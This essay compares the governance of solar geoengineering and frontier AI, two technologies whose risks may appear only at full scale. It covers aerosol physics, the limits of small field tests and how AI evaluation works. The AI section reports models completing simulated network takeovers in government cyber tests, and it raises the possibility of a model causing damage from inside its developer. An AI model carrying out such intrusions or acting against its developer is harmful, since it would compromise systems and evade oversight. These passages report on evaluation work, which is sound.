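# Governing technologies whose safety can only be learned at full scale: solar geoengineering and AI

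## The two technologies and the problem they share

Solar geoengineering, also called solar radiation modification (SRM), means deliberately reflecting some sunlight away from the Earth to cool it. The most studied method by far is stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI), which would add reflective particles, usually sulfate, to the upper atmosphere. A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. The two technologies have almost nothing in common technically, but they share a problem with safety testing. Some of the harms that people fear from each may not occur, or may not be detectable, in any trial smaller than real use. Developers may therefore have to build or run the full-scale version to learn whether it is safe, with everyone exposed to the result. Experts dispute how far this holds for either technology.

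### How stratospheric aerosol injection would work

Aircraft would carry sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere, which begins at about 8 km at high latitudes and about 20 km in the tropics. There the gas would react to form sulfuric acid, which would condense into fine droplets that scatter part of the incoming sunlight back to space. The Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* (2025), a policy briefing from Britain's academy of sciences, estimates that the conversion takes about a month and that the particles last one to two years. Particles lower in the atmosphere last only days or weeks. Winds would spread the droplets across a hemisphere within a few months.

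The short life of the particles shapes how SAI works. If a programme injects *E* million tonnes a year and the particles last *τ* years on average, the amount aloft settles at roughly *E* × *τ*. When the flights stop, that amount falls to about 37% after one lifetime and to under 5% after three. By contrast, a fifth of any pulse of carbon dioxide is still in the air a thousand years later. SAI would therefore mask warming only while the flights continued, perhaps for many decades, and a sudden, lasting halt after heavy use would bring rapid warming, known as termination shock.

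*τ* also varies with the injection rate. Heavier injection produces larger droplets, which scatter light less efficiently and fall out sooner, so each extra tonne cools less than the one before. Simulations suggest that this matters mainly above 10 to 20 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year. Location matters too. In climate models, injecting only near the equator, or in only one hemisphere, shifts tropical rainfall a great deal, while injecting at around 30° north and south cools more evenly.

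The Royal Society cites an estimate that 1 °C of cooling would require 1,800 take-offs a day with 15 tonnes on each flight, or almost 10 million tonnes a year. London's Heathrow airport has about 650 take-offs a day. Existing large aircraft can reach the stratosphere only at high latitudes, where the particles do not last as long, so an efficient programme would need a new fleet. Even so, recent estimates of the cost, including development, are a few tens of billions of dollars a year per degree of cooling, which a single large economy could pay.

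### The Pinatubo eruption

Volcanoes provide the natural example. Mount Pinatubo, in the Philippines, erupted on 15 June 1991. *Global Tracking of the SO2 Clouds From the June, 1991 Mount Pinatubo* (Bluth, Doiron and colleagues, 1992) estimates from satellite measurements that the eruption released about 20 million tons of sulfur dioxide, and reports that the cloud circled the Earth in about 22 days. According to NASA (2001), the aerosol cloud lowered global average temperature by 0.5 °C through 1992.

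Those are the familiar figures, and newer estimates are lower. The Royal Society gives 10 to 15 million tonnes and a peak cooling of 0.3 to 0.5 °C by mid-1992. Dividing the cooling by the mass gives 0.025 °C per million tonnes for the older figures and 0.02 to 0.05 °C for the newer ones. Even this crude measure varies by a factor of two and a half, although a suite of satellites observed the eruption.

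The Pinatubo figure is also not quite what a planner would want, because the cooling efficacy of SAI means degrees of global cooling per million tonnes injected *each year*, and Pinatubo was a single pulse. Oceans respond slowly. In model simulations of a sustained push on the climate, about half of the full temperature response arrives within ten years and about two-thirds within a century. Pinatubo's aerosol thinned out long before the oceans could fully respond, so land cooled much faster than water. Researchers can learn little or nothing from such a pulse about what decades of injection would do to El Niño and other recurring swings in the circulation. Pinatubo did establish that sulfate in the stratosphere cools the planet, and it gave modellers a real event against which to check their chemistry and simulated droplets.

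### How developers build and release a frontier model

A language model is a neural network that uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to predict what comes next in a text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer feeds the network trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words). At each step, an algorithm compares the network's prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. The resulting model can imitate many kinds of text but is hard to control. In post-training, developers shape it into an assistant or an agent, partly by rewarding answers that human or automated graders prefer, and partly by giving it mathematics or programming problems and rewarding solutions that pass a check. The developer has to discover the model's abilities by watching what it does, because no engineer wrote them in by hand.

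Pre-deployment evaluation is meant to make that discovery. Testers give the model exams and practical tasks, look for dangerous abilities such as breaking into computer systems, and try to provoke it into misbehaving. Some of this testing happens during training, on unfinished versions. Internal deployment usually comes next, or at the same time. The developer's staff and automated systems use the model, often to write software and run experiments. External deployment follows, perhaps to a few selected customers and then to the public. Most leading developers keep the model's parameters on their own machines and sell access. Others publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

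"Scale" means two things here. The first is the amount of computation used to train a model. As a rule of thumb, pretraining takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of text needs roughly 10²⁶ operations. More computation tends to produce a more capable model, and the developer cannot examine that model until most of the computation is done. The second is how widely the model is used. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful in one conversation out of ten million. A test of 100,000 conversations would miss it 99 times in 100. With a billion conversations a day, it would happen about a hundred times daily.

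AI developers can separate the two kinds of scale, but an SAI programme cannot. A company can train the largest model in the world and let only fifty people use it, whereas the effects of injecting ten million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year cannot be confined to a small group. AI therefore has a stage at which the full-size model exists but the public is not yet using it. It is unclear how much protection this stage offers, because a sufficiently capable model might do damage from inside the company that built it.

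### The dilemma of control

The British scholar David Collingridge gave the best-known account of the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that to avoid a technology's harms, people must foresee them while they can still change the technology, which is seldom possible. Early on, the technology is easy to change but its social effects are unforeseeable. Later, "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's own example, the car. In 1908 anyone could have altered its design or use, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the problems with lead in petrol. By the time everybody knew about these, other technologies had developed around the car, so changing one required changing many others.

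Genus and Stirling (2018) found, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, that writers on responsible innovation cite the dilemma more than they engage with the work behind it. That work includes a remedy. Collingridge thought trying to predict better was futile and instead advised corrigibility, which means choosing options whose mistakes are found quickly and cost little to undo, and continuing to look for those mistakes. He admitted that this is expensive. Croy replies that without *some* prediction nobody can decide how much to spend on correctability. In 1908 no one could have estimated the cost of a network of air-pollution monitors, because no one had a reason to want it. Croy thinks foresight is a matter of degree. An electric car in 1990 was new, but its designers had eighty years of motoring to learn from.

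The record since 1980 mostly supports Croy. Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law, reviews it in *Social Control of Technological Risks* and finds that societies have coped well with many new technologies that cause harm in known ways, such as a new kind of factory that emits a familiar pollutant. This experience is of some help with SAI, because its sulfur chemistry has long been studied, although the monsoon's response has not. It helps much less with frontier AI, which has no measurable substance whose flow tracks the danger. Parson puts both climate engineering and AI in his most difficult group, technologies so loosely defined that one name covers many different activities and risks. Regulators who regulate such a technology by name may miss what causes the harm.

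The problem that SAI and frontier AI share is narrower than Collingridge's. The early ignorance he described often ends while most of the world is still unexposed to the technology. In the 1950s, the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit worked out in Los Angeles how car exhaust became smog. The city was in effect an unplanned trial of mass car use, so people elsewhere could learn from it without first filling their own streets with cars. But if the uncertainty is about how the whole climate responds to decades of injection, or how a model more capable than any before it behaves, there may be no smaller case to learn from, and only the risky act itself can produce the missing knowledge.

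This can be pictured as a curve that plots how much a trial reveals against its size. For most drugs the curve climbs early, because a trial of a few thousand patients reveals the common side effects before millions of people take the drug. With a scale-dependent risk, the curve stays nearly flat across every sub-scale test (any trial smaller than the use it is meant to inform) and climbs only near full size, when most of the exposure has already happened. The curve may be flat because the effect is present but too small to distinguish from noise, like a slight change in a region's rainfall. It may also be flat because there is nothing yet to detect, as when the droplets have not grown large or the AI model is still too weak to attempt what worries its makers. Better instruments help only when the problem is noise.

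Parson discusses three earlier cases in which the research itself might have carried a catastrophic risk: the first recombinant-DNA experiments in the 1970s, later work to make dangerous influenza viruses transmissible between mammals, and particle colliders that a few physicists feared might set off a runaway event. Knowledge was very poor in all three. Experts could not agree on whether the danger was real, and analogies with better-known processes gave only weak upper limits on its probability. Control, though, was strong, because public funders could attach conditions or withdraw funding and the researchers formed small, close-knit groups. The DNA and collider work went ahead without disaster, which Parson concedes could reflect good judgement or luck. Extending his test to solar geoengineering and AI is an inference, and it suggests that control would be weaker. Frontier training is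 concentrated in a few firms and very large data centres, which should help, but those firms compete with one another and rely mainly on private money. SAI would need a conspicuous fleet of aircraft, yet no public funder could count on stopping a determined government.

### Where the two stand in December 2026

No one has ever deployed SAI at scale. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026) still describes SRM as "a set of proposed technologies" and reports that many US state legislatures introduced bills between 2024 and 2026 to ban or strictly regulate outdoor research and deployment. Even so, the company Stardust Solutions has raised major funding to design a proprietary system that it wants to have deployable by 2030, according to *SRM Governance Horizons* (Peterson and Nicholson, 2025). Its chief executive has pledged not to deploy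 without approval from governments, according to the law and policy site Just Security.

AI, by contrast, already has more than a billion users, and businesses and public bodies have rebuilt parts of their work around it. In Collingridge's terms, SAI is still at the early stage, when a technology is easy to stop but poorly understood. AI is at both stages at once. Each new frontier model is at the early stage, since even its developer does not fully understand it, but it enters an industry with the established customers, investors and habits of the late stage. Holding back one model is technically easy, but commercially much harder than it would have been before users were waiting for it.

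### Earlier comparisons

Little published work compares solar geoengineering with AI. The most direct attempt is a series from the Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering, which draws lessons for solar geoengineering from gene editing, carbon dioxide removal and AI. Peterson and Nicholson opened the series with *When Governance Lags* (March 2026). They chose AI for what it might teach about security and restraint when several disruptive technologies develop at once. They call their work partial and tentative, and offer the comparisons "as orientation rather than prediction". *From Taboo to Assumed* (Hassan and Peterson, April 2026) describes how carbon removal, once a disreputable idea, advanced faster than its governance.

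In June the Alliance and a partner organisation brought together nearly twenty people from AI, public health, energy and climate intervention for two days in Washington. *Readiness Is Not a Destination* (Peterson, 2026), published in July, reports a good deal of agreement that institutions should grow alongside research and not after it. Participants agreed less about what solar geoengineering is, and one said the field had not settled whether solar geoengineering was the pandemic or the vaccine. The group also saw a danger that institutions could commit themselves before the evidence has matured. These points all concern how prepared institutions are, and the paper hardly discusses whether a small test can reveal a large danger.

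Scholars of AI governance have looked for models in fields other than solar geoengineering. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of that literature, covers precedents such as nuclear safeguards, arms control, civil aviation, the CERN physics laboratory and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Most of these are templates for an international body, so they are less useful to someone deciding whether an experiment is safe to begin.

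Risk researchers have also compared SAI with gene drives, genetic changes engineered to spread through a wild population faster than ordinary inheritance would allow. Both technologies aim at a public good, involve deep uncertainty, and could be deployed by one actor without its neighbours' consent. But SAI needs constant renewal, and its particles fall out within a year or two of the last flight, whereas a gene drive propagates itself after one or a few releases. AI can resemble either technology in this respect. A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, but it cannot recall the copies of an open-weight model.

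## Can solar geoengineering be tested below full scale?

In January 2010 the climate scientist Alan Robock and three colleagues argued in a *Science* article, *A Test for Geoengineering?*, that "geoengineering cannot be tested without full-scale implementation". A year later another group assessed that claim quantitatively and found it too strong. In 2026 Reflective, an organisation that plans and promotes research on SAI, estimated what researchers could learn from much smaller releases.

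People who disagree about whether solar geoengineering can be tested below full scale are partly talking about different effects. The size of the droplets formed by an injection affects how much sunlight they reflect, which affects global temperature and, in turn, regional rainfall and harvests. Every step is uncertain, and studying the later steps takes a much larger test than studying the earlier ones.

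### Robock's argument

Robock and colleagues ruled out a local trial. Past eruptions and climate simulations suggested that particles injected over the Arctic would cool the atmosphere as far south as 30°N and weaken the summer monsoons of Africa and Asia, contrary to other researchers' suggestion that an Arctic test might affect only the Arctic. Robock and colleagues thought the remaining option, injecting a little everywhere and slowly raising the dose while watching for harm, would fail too.

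Small tests are limited partly because a release into clean air doesn't reproduce how droplets would grow in a working programme. An aircraft can release sulfur into clean stratospheric air, and a second aircraft can sample the plume for the first minutes or hours. A working programme would inject sulfur into air that already held droplets from earlier flights. Those droplets would take up the new material and grow larger than those that volcanic eruptions typically produce, so each tonne of sulfur would cool less.

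Natural variation in the weather also limits what a small test can show. In simulations cited by Robock and colleagues, 5 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year (one Pinatubo every four years) lowered the global temperature but also reduced summer rain in Africa and Asia, which could affect food and water for more than two billion people. With a much smaller dose, nobody could distinguish an effect on the monsoon from ordinary variation. As evidence, they cite the eruptions of Kasatochi in 2008 (1.5 million tonnes) and Sarychev in 2009 (about 2 million), neither of which produced a measurable climate response. At Pinatubo's 0.02 to 0.05 °C per million tonnes, these eruptions would have cooled the planet by 0.03 to 0.1 °C, which ordinary variation can mask. The lack of a measurable response therefore doesn't show that a release of this size is harmless.

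Local harms take longest to rule out, because weather varies more in one district than across the globe. Robock and colleagues thought a ten-year experiment might establish a global signal, but nobody could rule out a bad outcome for a particular region beforehand. A prudent experimenter would have to plan for that outcome, and would find it hard to attribute even a major crop failure to the injections. Injecting several million tonnes a year for ten years would, in their view, essentially be deployment.

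A small test would affect the climate and particular regions too weakly to distinguish from noise, and it would not cause the droplet growth at all.

### A decade at a tenth of the strength

In *Can we test geoengineering?*, MacMynowski, Keith and colleagues (2011) addressed the problem of noise. They agreed with many of Robock's points, set droplet growth aside, and asked how well a test could measure the climate's response to reduced sunlight. Climate scientists measure such a change in the planet's energy balance, called a forcing, in watts per square metre. Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 3.7.

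A small, steady cooling is hard to separate from everything else that alters the climate over the same years. MacMynowski and colleagues therefore considered turning the cooling up and down on a fixed cycle and looking for a temperature change on the same cycle. They used HadCM3L, a UK Met Office model of the atmosphere and ocean, and ran it twelve times for 500 simulated years each. In each run the sun brightened and dimmed by 0.5%, 1% or 2%, over a cycle of between 2 and 64 years. They also ran the model with a constant sun to measure how much its climate varies on its own, and this variation roughly matched the real record.

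The precision of a test then follows from a short formula:

σ = 1 / (*s* × *u* × √*N*)

Here σ is the error as a fraction of the response, *u* is the forcing in watts per square metre, *N* is the length of the test in years, and *s* is the signal-to-noise ratio for a one-watt test lasting one year. For global temperature *s* is 0.83, for rain over all land 0.66, and for rain over India 0.27. A one-watt test, more than a quarter of what it would take to offset doubled carbon dioxide, would therefore need about 23 years to measure the response to within 25% for temperature, 37 years for rain over all land, and about 220 years for rain over India. Accepting a 50% error for India would shorten that test to about 50 years. Halving the forcing would quadruple all of these times.

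A planner doesn't need an accurate measurement to rule out the worst cases, and this is where MacMynowski and colleagues disagree with Robock. They considered a ten-year test at 0.4 watts per square meter, about a tenth of the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide. By the formula, the error would be nearly as large as the response, so the test would be almost useless as a measurement. But it could still show, with 90% confidence, that the true response to a forcing the size of doubled carbon dioxide, building up over about 70 years, would be no more than 1.5 °C above the estimate.

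That ceiling is fairly high. If the test pointed to 2 °C, the experimenters could conclude that the true figure was probably below 3.5 °C. In 2007, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had already judged it very likely to be between 1 and 3 °C. The test would be more useful as an independent check, made on a real planet, than as a way to get a more precise estimate. MacMynowski and colleagues expected that researchers could do better by using existing knowledge of the physics and looking for the predicted geographical pattern of change.

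The ceiling also covers only the fast part of the response. Clouds, water vapour and snow react within a few years, so a ten-year test would pick up their effects but miss slow changes in ocean circulation. MacMynowski and colleagues estimated the long-term response by multiplying the response to a four-year cycle by about 3.5, a factor they took from the climate model HadCM3L. The right factor depends partly on how sensitive the climate is, which the test is supposed to measure. Even a one-watt test would take more than 50 years to reveal temperature changes over most of the planet at the scale of a single model grid cell, a few hundred kilometres across, and longer to reveal changes in rain.

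The experiment was also easier in HadCM3L than it would be in practice, because the researchers simply dimmed the model's sun instead of simulating sulfate, which lingers after it is injected. If the droplets last a year on average, varying the injections smoothly over a four-year cycle would make the cloud's thickness swing only a little more than half as much as it would if the cloud responded immediately.

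The proposed test is also larger than "a tenth" suggests. A steady forcing of 0.4 watts would cool HadCM3L by roughly a quarter of a degree. By Reflective's figures for cooling efficacy, given below, that would take about 1.5 to 3.5 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year. MacMynowski and colleagues accept that the test could accurately be called "sub-scale deployment". They refute the claim that only a full-scale test would work, but the test they propose instead would still cover the whole planet.

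### Why short tests exaggerate the loss of rain

After Pinatubo erupted, the Asian monsoon of 1992 was much weaker than usual. Robock and colleagues rightly treat this as a warning about solar geoengineering, but MacMynowski and colleagues show why nobody should predict the effects of full-scale deployment by directly scaling up the monsoon's response.

Monsoon rain depends on the contrast between warm land and cooler sea. Land cools faster than water, so a sudden dimming immediately reduces both the contrast and the rain. If the dimming continues, the sea cools too. Global temperature keeps falling, but the loss of rain per degree of cooling shrinks. In the climate model HadCM3L, rain over India changed up to seven times as much per degree under a two-year cycle of dimming as it did in the long run, depending on the season in which the dimming peaked.

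Suppose, as a made-up example, that an eruption cools the planet by 0.3 °C and cuts Indian rain by 6%. Scaled up, that is a 20% loss per degree of cooling. If the eruption exaggerates the long-term effect sevenfold, the long-term loss is closer to 3% per degree. A government might reject SAI for the wrong reason if it relied on the 20% figure, or stop too soon if a short test exaggerated the loss in the same way.

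The correction comes from one model, HadCM3L, and omits the warming of the lower stratosphere. Real sulfate causes this warming by absorbing some radiation, but a dimmer sun does not. Reflective's *Tropical Circulation* cites simulations in which this warming dried many of the rainiest parts of the tropics, even though the injections were meant to keep the two hemispheres in balance. The long-term loss of rain could therefore be worse than in HadCM3L, though still smaller per degree than after a volcanic eruption.

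Ozone loss per degree of cooling may also be greater in a small test than at full scale. Some of the reactions that destroy ozone take place on the surface of the droplets, and small injections create more surface per degree of cooling than large ones. In the simulations that Reflective reviews, Antarctic ozone loss is disproportionately large at the start of a deployment, partly for this reason and partly because the stratosphere still holds more chlorine and bromine from older chemicals than it will later.

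### What ten tonnes could measure

In January 2026, Reflective launched a public database of the technical unknowns in SAI, which now lists 23 (Reflective, 2026). Reflective wants outdoor experiments to go ahead, so its estimates of their value deserve some suspicion, but it publishes its assumptions in enough detail for others to check.

Reflective's *Why field experiments will be necessary to understand stratospheric aerosol injection* bases its case for small releases on what happens behind the aircraft, which it divides into seven processes. Scientists understand four of them fairly well: the oxidation of the released gas, its condensation onto existing particles, the merging of particles that collide, and the reflection of light. They know much less about how the gas mixes in the aircraft's wake, how the plume then spreads, and how new particles form. These three come early and set the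 conditions for the rest. The final droplet size strongly affects cooling. According to Reflective's *Aerosol Size Distribution*, an increase in radius from 0.35 to 0.5 thousandths of a millimetre roughly halves the cooling per tonne.

Volcanic eruptions are a poor substitute for a test of solar geoengineering. They emit ash as well as sulfur, in a cloud much larger than an aircraft's plume. Modellers have also adjusted their models to match the Pinatubo eruption, so reproducing its effects is not an independent test of a model.

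Reflective proposes at least two field seasons, each with one or two releases of about 10 tonnes of sulfur dioxide from a modified aircraft. Instruments on a second aircraft and balloons would track each plume for two to four weeks. The first week would mainly show how new particles form, and the later weeks how they merge. Ten tonnes is less than 2% of the sulfur dioxide that the world's aircraft emit in a day. Reflective's deliberately pessimistic calculation puts the temperature change at no more than a hundred-thousandth of a degree. The main physical danger would be to the crews, since pure sulfur dioxide is toxic.

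Some of the work can be done without releasing any material. Engineers can simulate wake mixing with software built to study condensation trails. Reflective is considering studying how plumes spread by sending up pairs of balloons tied together, cutting the tie at altitude and tracking how fast they drift apart.

The estimate of how much the ten-tonne releases would narrow the uncertainty about cooling efficacy starts from *G6-1.5K-SAI and G6sulfur* (2026), a comparison of climate models. Four models that simulate injection at 30° north and south give very similar results, 0.10 to 0.12 °C of cooling per million tonnes a year. Reflective's *How much would experiments involving SO2 releases reduce our uncertainty* treats this agreement as probably accidental. Efficacy is the amount of haze that a tonne creates multiplied by the cooling that a given amount of haze causes. Both vary widely between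 models, but the models that make the most haze per tonne happen to be the ones whose climate reacts least to it, so the differences nearly cancel.

Reflective saw little physical reason for that pattern, so it multiplied each model's haze figure by every model's cooling figure. The 10th to 90th percentiles of the sixteen products run from 0.07 to 0.17 °C of cooling per million tonnes a year. These figures are higher than the crude figure from Pinatubo partly because they describe a climate that has had decades to respond to a large programme.

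Reflective then worked backwards to find what a small test could settle:

- The haze per tonne accounts for 54% of the variance in efficacy (the variance is the square of the spread). Droplet size accounts for 74% of that, assuming that the models disagree about how long droplets last only because their winds differ. So droplet size accounts for about 40% of the variance.
- Researchers could follow a ten-tonne plume for about a month. In a set of 180 simulations of Pinatubo with varied settings, processes involving small particles explained about 20% of the variation in haze after a year. Reflective assumes that the test would settle these completely.
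- Larger particles explained the other 80%. Reflective's scientists judged that the test might settle half of this, which brings the total to 60%.
- Sixty per cent of 40% is 24%, or about a quarter.

The guess of one half is the weakest step. Reflective acknowledges that the plume may thin out too fast for anyone to count the larger droplets, in which case the test would settle only the 20%, and the reduction would fall from 24% to 8%. Even a 24% reduction in variance would narrow the range itself by only about an eighth, from 0.07–0.17 °C to roughly 0.07–0.16 °C.

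A better argument for the small test is that every model may be wrong in the same way. All four represent particles by similar simplified methods, and most models of this kind use a formula for particle formation that gives rates far above those seen in laboratory chambers. One of Reflective's scientists says in SRM360's *Towards a roadmap for sunlight reflection research* that agreement between models does not necessarily mean agreement with reality. A ten-tonne test might be enough to expose an error that all four models share, which the spread between them doesn't measure.

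### What 25,000 tonnes would add

After a month, much of the sulfur dioxide in a ten-tonne plume would still be gas. The droplets formed from it would keep growing, spread across the hemisphere and fall out over the following year or so, far too diluted to track. Reflective's *Aerosol evolution and transport experiment* therefore proposes releasing about 25,000 tonnes over one season in one hemisphere, or roughly 250 tonnes a day. Satellites could track the cloud for many months. The 2024 eruption of the Ruang volcano in Indonesia released about twelve times that total, with no measurable effect on the climate.

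This experiment would measure things the small one cannot, especially how long the droplets last and where the winds carry them. The models in Reflective's comparison differ by a factor of two in the sulfate's lifetime.

Reflective thinks the larger test could remove at most two thirds of the uncertainty in efficacy. The figure comes from three older models. Their efficacies ranged from 0.06 to 0.12 °C per million tonnes a year in simulations of injection at the equator. In simulations that dimmed the sun instead, which removes all differences in how the models treat particles, the equivalent range was 0.07 to 0.09 °C, two thirds narrower. Reflective calls this an upper bound because models differ more on where particles go after equatorial injection than after injection at 30° north and south.

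The two-thirds figure is a cut in the width of the range, while the quarter for the small test is a cut in variance, so the two figures are not directly comparable. By the variance method, a perfect 25,000-tonne experiment would remove the 54% of the variance that comes from uncertainty about how much haze each tonne produces. That would narrow the range by about a third rather than two thirds, to roughly 0.08–0.15 °C. The remaining uncertainty is about how strongly the climate reacts to a given amount of haze, which measuring the haze cannot reduce.

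The larger test would not fully answer Robock's point about dense clouds either. Cooling by 0.5 °C would take about 3 to 7 million tonnes a year, more than a hundred times what the experiment would release, so droplets in the experiment's thinner cloud would collide less often. *Uncertainties of SAI efficiency and impacts* (2026) compares two ways of representing droplets in the same climate model. The results differ especially at 25 million tonnes of sulfur a year (50 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide), where the more detailed method puts more of the mass into large droplets and each tonne aloft reflects less. Robock's objection is therefore strongest against heavy use. Crowding matters little at lower rates in the simulations, but that result depends on the particle physics that is in doubt.

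And a 25,000-tonne season would teach nobody anything about global temperature. Here is a rough illustration:

- 0.025 million tonnes × 0.07 °C = about 0.002 °C
- 0.025 million tonnes × 0.17 °C = about 0.004 °C

Suppose that global temperature varies by about 0.1 °C from one year to the next, with El Niño as the largest cause. The cooling from the flights would then be roughly 25 to 60 times smaller than this variation. Averaging over many years reduces the noise, but only by the square root of the number of years. If each year's variation were independent and the climate were otherwise stable, the flights would have to continue for roughly 1,500 to 9,000 years before the cooling stood out with 95% confidence. Even this estimate is optimistic, because Reflective's efficacy figures assume decades of response, and a single season would cool less. At a million tonnes a year, the cooling would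 be about as large as the yearly variation.

### Which unknowns yield to small tests

Reflective's *Methodology* for its database rates each unknown by the scale of test that would be needed to reduce it materially, from computer models to 20 years of sustained cooling.

| Unknown | Smallest scale at which Reflective expects real progress |
|---|---|
| Droplet size | 10 to 100 tonnes |
| Movement of droplets through the stratosphere | 10 to 100 tonnes in the database, though the proposed experiment needs about 25,000 |
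| Ozone | More than 1 million tonnes a year (about 0.1 °C of cooling) |
| El Niño | At least 0.5 °C of cooling for at least 20 years |
| Monsoons and tropical circulation | At least 0.5 °C of cooling for at least 20 years |
| Crops and other vegetation | At least 0.5 °C of cooling for at least 20 years |

The ratings are subjective, as Reflective acknowledges, but they agree with the calculations of MacMynowski and colleagues about which questions take longest.

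The physics of the particles is the part most open to small tests. Smith (2025), in a presentation on field experiments, also names the size of mature droplets as the question to answer first. In a 2025 letter to *The Guardian*, the climate scientists Raymond Pierrehumbert and Michael Mann complained that Britain's programme of field trials had made no case that such trials could answer the really important questions about sustained, global use. O'Loughlin and Visioni (2025), in *When Are Small-Scale Field Experiments in Solar Geoengineering Worth Pursuing?*, concede that small experiments cannot resolve most large-scale climate uncertainties. But they reply that the letter overlooks the trials' purpose, which is to correct parts of the climate models used to make global predictions.

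That reply is fair, but new measurements help only if they are used to improve the models. According to Reflective, no modelling group has a systematic procedure for turning new measurements into better particle code. Even a model that simulates the droplets perfectly can still get the monsoon wrong. In EGU's *Advances in Understanding Solar Radiation Modification Technologies* (2026), a set of abstracts from a European geoscience conference, McGraw and Polvani report that SAI can cause substantial regional changes in tropical rain, and that poorly understood cloud processes are a key source of the uncertainty. Studying a plume in the stratosphere would not show how those clouds behave.

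Small tests might resolve some of the uncertainty about ozone, but not all of it. For a programme that cools by 0.5 °C, most models show springtime losses over Antarctica well below those of the 1990s. But the models rely on assumed rates for reactions on the droplets, and Reflective warns that the true loss could be much higher if those rates are wrong. Earlier versions of one widely used British model left out these reactions on injected sulfate, and so showed no polar ozone loss from them. Sampling a small plume might reveal such an omission, but it would not show how the polar winds respond to a full-sized cloud.

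A test of a million tonnes a year or more can measure the fast part of the global temperature response. That is small compared with full use but far too large to call a small test. No short test can measure the slow part, and changes in regional rain are even harder to detect. A loss of rain that takes 50 years to detect must be modest compared with the usual swings from year to year, and MacMynowski and colleagues note that most local changes from their test would be undetectably small. That is some comfort, but less for farmers who depend on rain, because a slight fall in average rainfall can make failed seasons more common long before anyone can prove that the average has changed.

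Other unknowns depend on what people decide. Visioni (2026), in *A framework for understanding and narrowing modeling uncertainties for Stratospheric Aerosol Injection*, finds that global temperature and rainfall under SAI depend mainly on how much cooling people choose. The choice of where and how to inject matters more for individual regions. Reflective leaves social and political unknowns out of its database. It dropped an early entry on the physical effects of an interruption because the likelihood and length of an interruption were much more uncertain than the physics, and both depend on people. A ten-tonne release would show how the public reacts to a release of that size, but it would reveal little about whether governments would keep cutting emissions once the planet was cooler, or whom they would blame for a drought.

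## What can be learned about an AI system before frontier training and wide release?

Before the public uses a frontier model, its developer can run the finished model millions of times. How much this helps depends on the harm, because scale matters to AI in four ways. Some abilities appear only with more training. Some failures are too rare to appear in a test of ordinary size. Everyday misbehaviour may become more or less common when prompts come from real users rather than tests. And many agents or users together may cause harm that none would cause alone.

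As of December 2026, developers can estimate everyday misbehaviour fairly well before release, and can roughly estimate some rare failures. They can often find a new ability before release, but only after training the model that has it. They still mostly cannot assess in advance the combined effects of many agents and users, or the failures that arise when people use a model in new ways. These judgements are based on studies of AI alone, so the comparisons with solar geoengineering are inferences.

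### Abilities that appear with more training

Before a frontier training run, a developer can train a series of much smaller models and extrapolate from their results. This works well for the average error in predicting the next token, which falls smoothly as computation grows. Researchers have disagreed about whether extrapolation also works for abilities.

Wei and colleagues argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that larger models often have abilities that could not have been predicted by extrapolating from smaller ones. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In one of their examples, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on simple arithmetic until training computation reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and then scores rose sharply.

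Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer is five tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right 50% of the time will get about 3% of answers right. At 80% per token, the figure is 33%, and at 95% it is 77%, so steady improvement per token looks like a sudden jump in the score. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, many of the jumps became smooth curves.

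Tests of hacking ability show the same pattern. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which an attacker takes over in 32 steps. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Anthropic's later Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to complete the takeover, in 3 of its 10 attempts.

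So Schaeffer and colleagues were largely right about why abilities seem to appear suddenly. That is limited comfort to a developer, because a network's owner cares about whether the intruder gets in. A smoothly rising score helps forecasters only if they know how high it must get before complete attacks begin to succeed, and the institute's experience since April suggests that this is hard to judge.

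After testing Mythos Preview, the AI Security Institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. The institute then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, and that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

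*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 of 11 runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in 12 of 12. The first result implies, with 95% confidence, that GPT-6 Astra's true success rate is at least 76%. The institute had spent five months on Zero Energy, and its chief executive wrote that his team had expected the network to hold for much longer.

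The result concerns what the models can do, not what a member of the public can do with them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the testers had switched off the model's safeguards, that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

A test graded by difficulty shows a smaller change between the same two generations. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on attacks against real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult group. A forecaster would have seen the success rate roughly double on the hard challenges, but rise from zero to 100% on Zero Energy.

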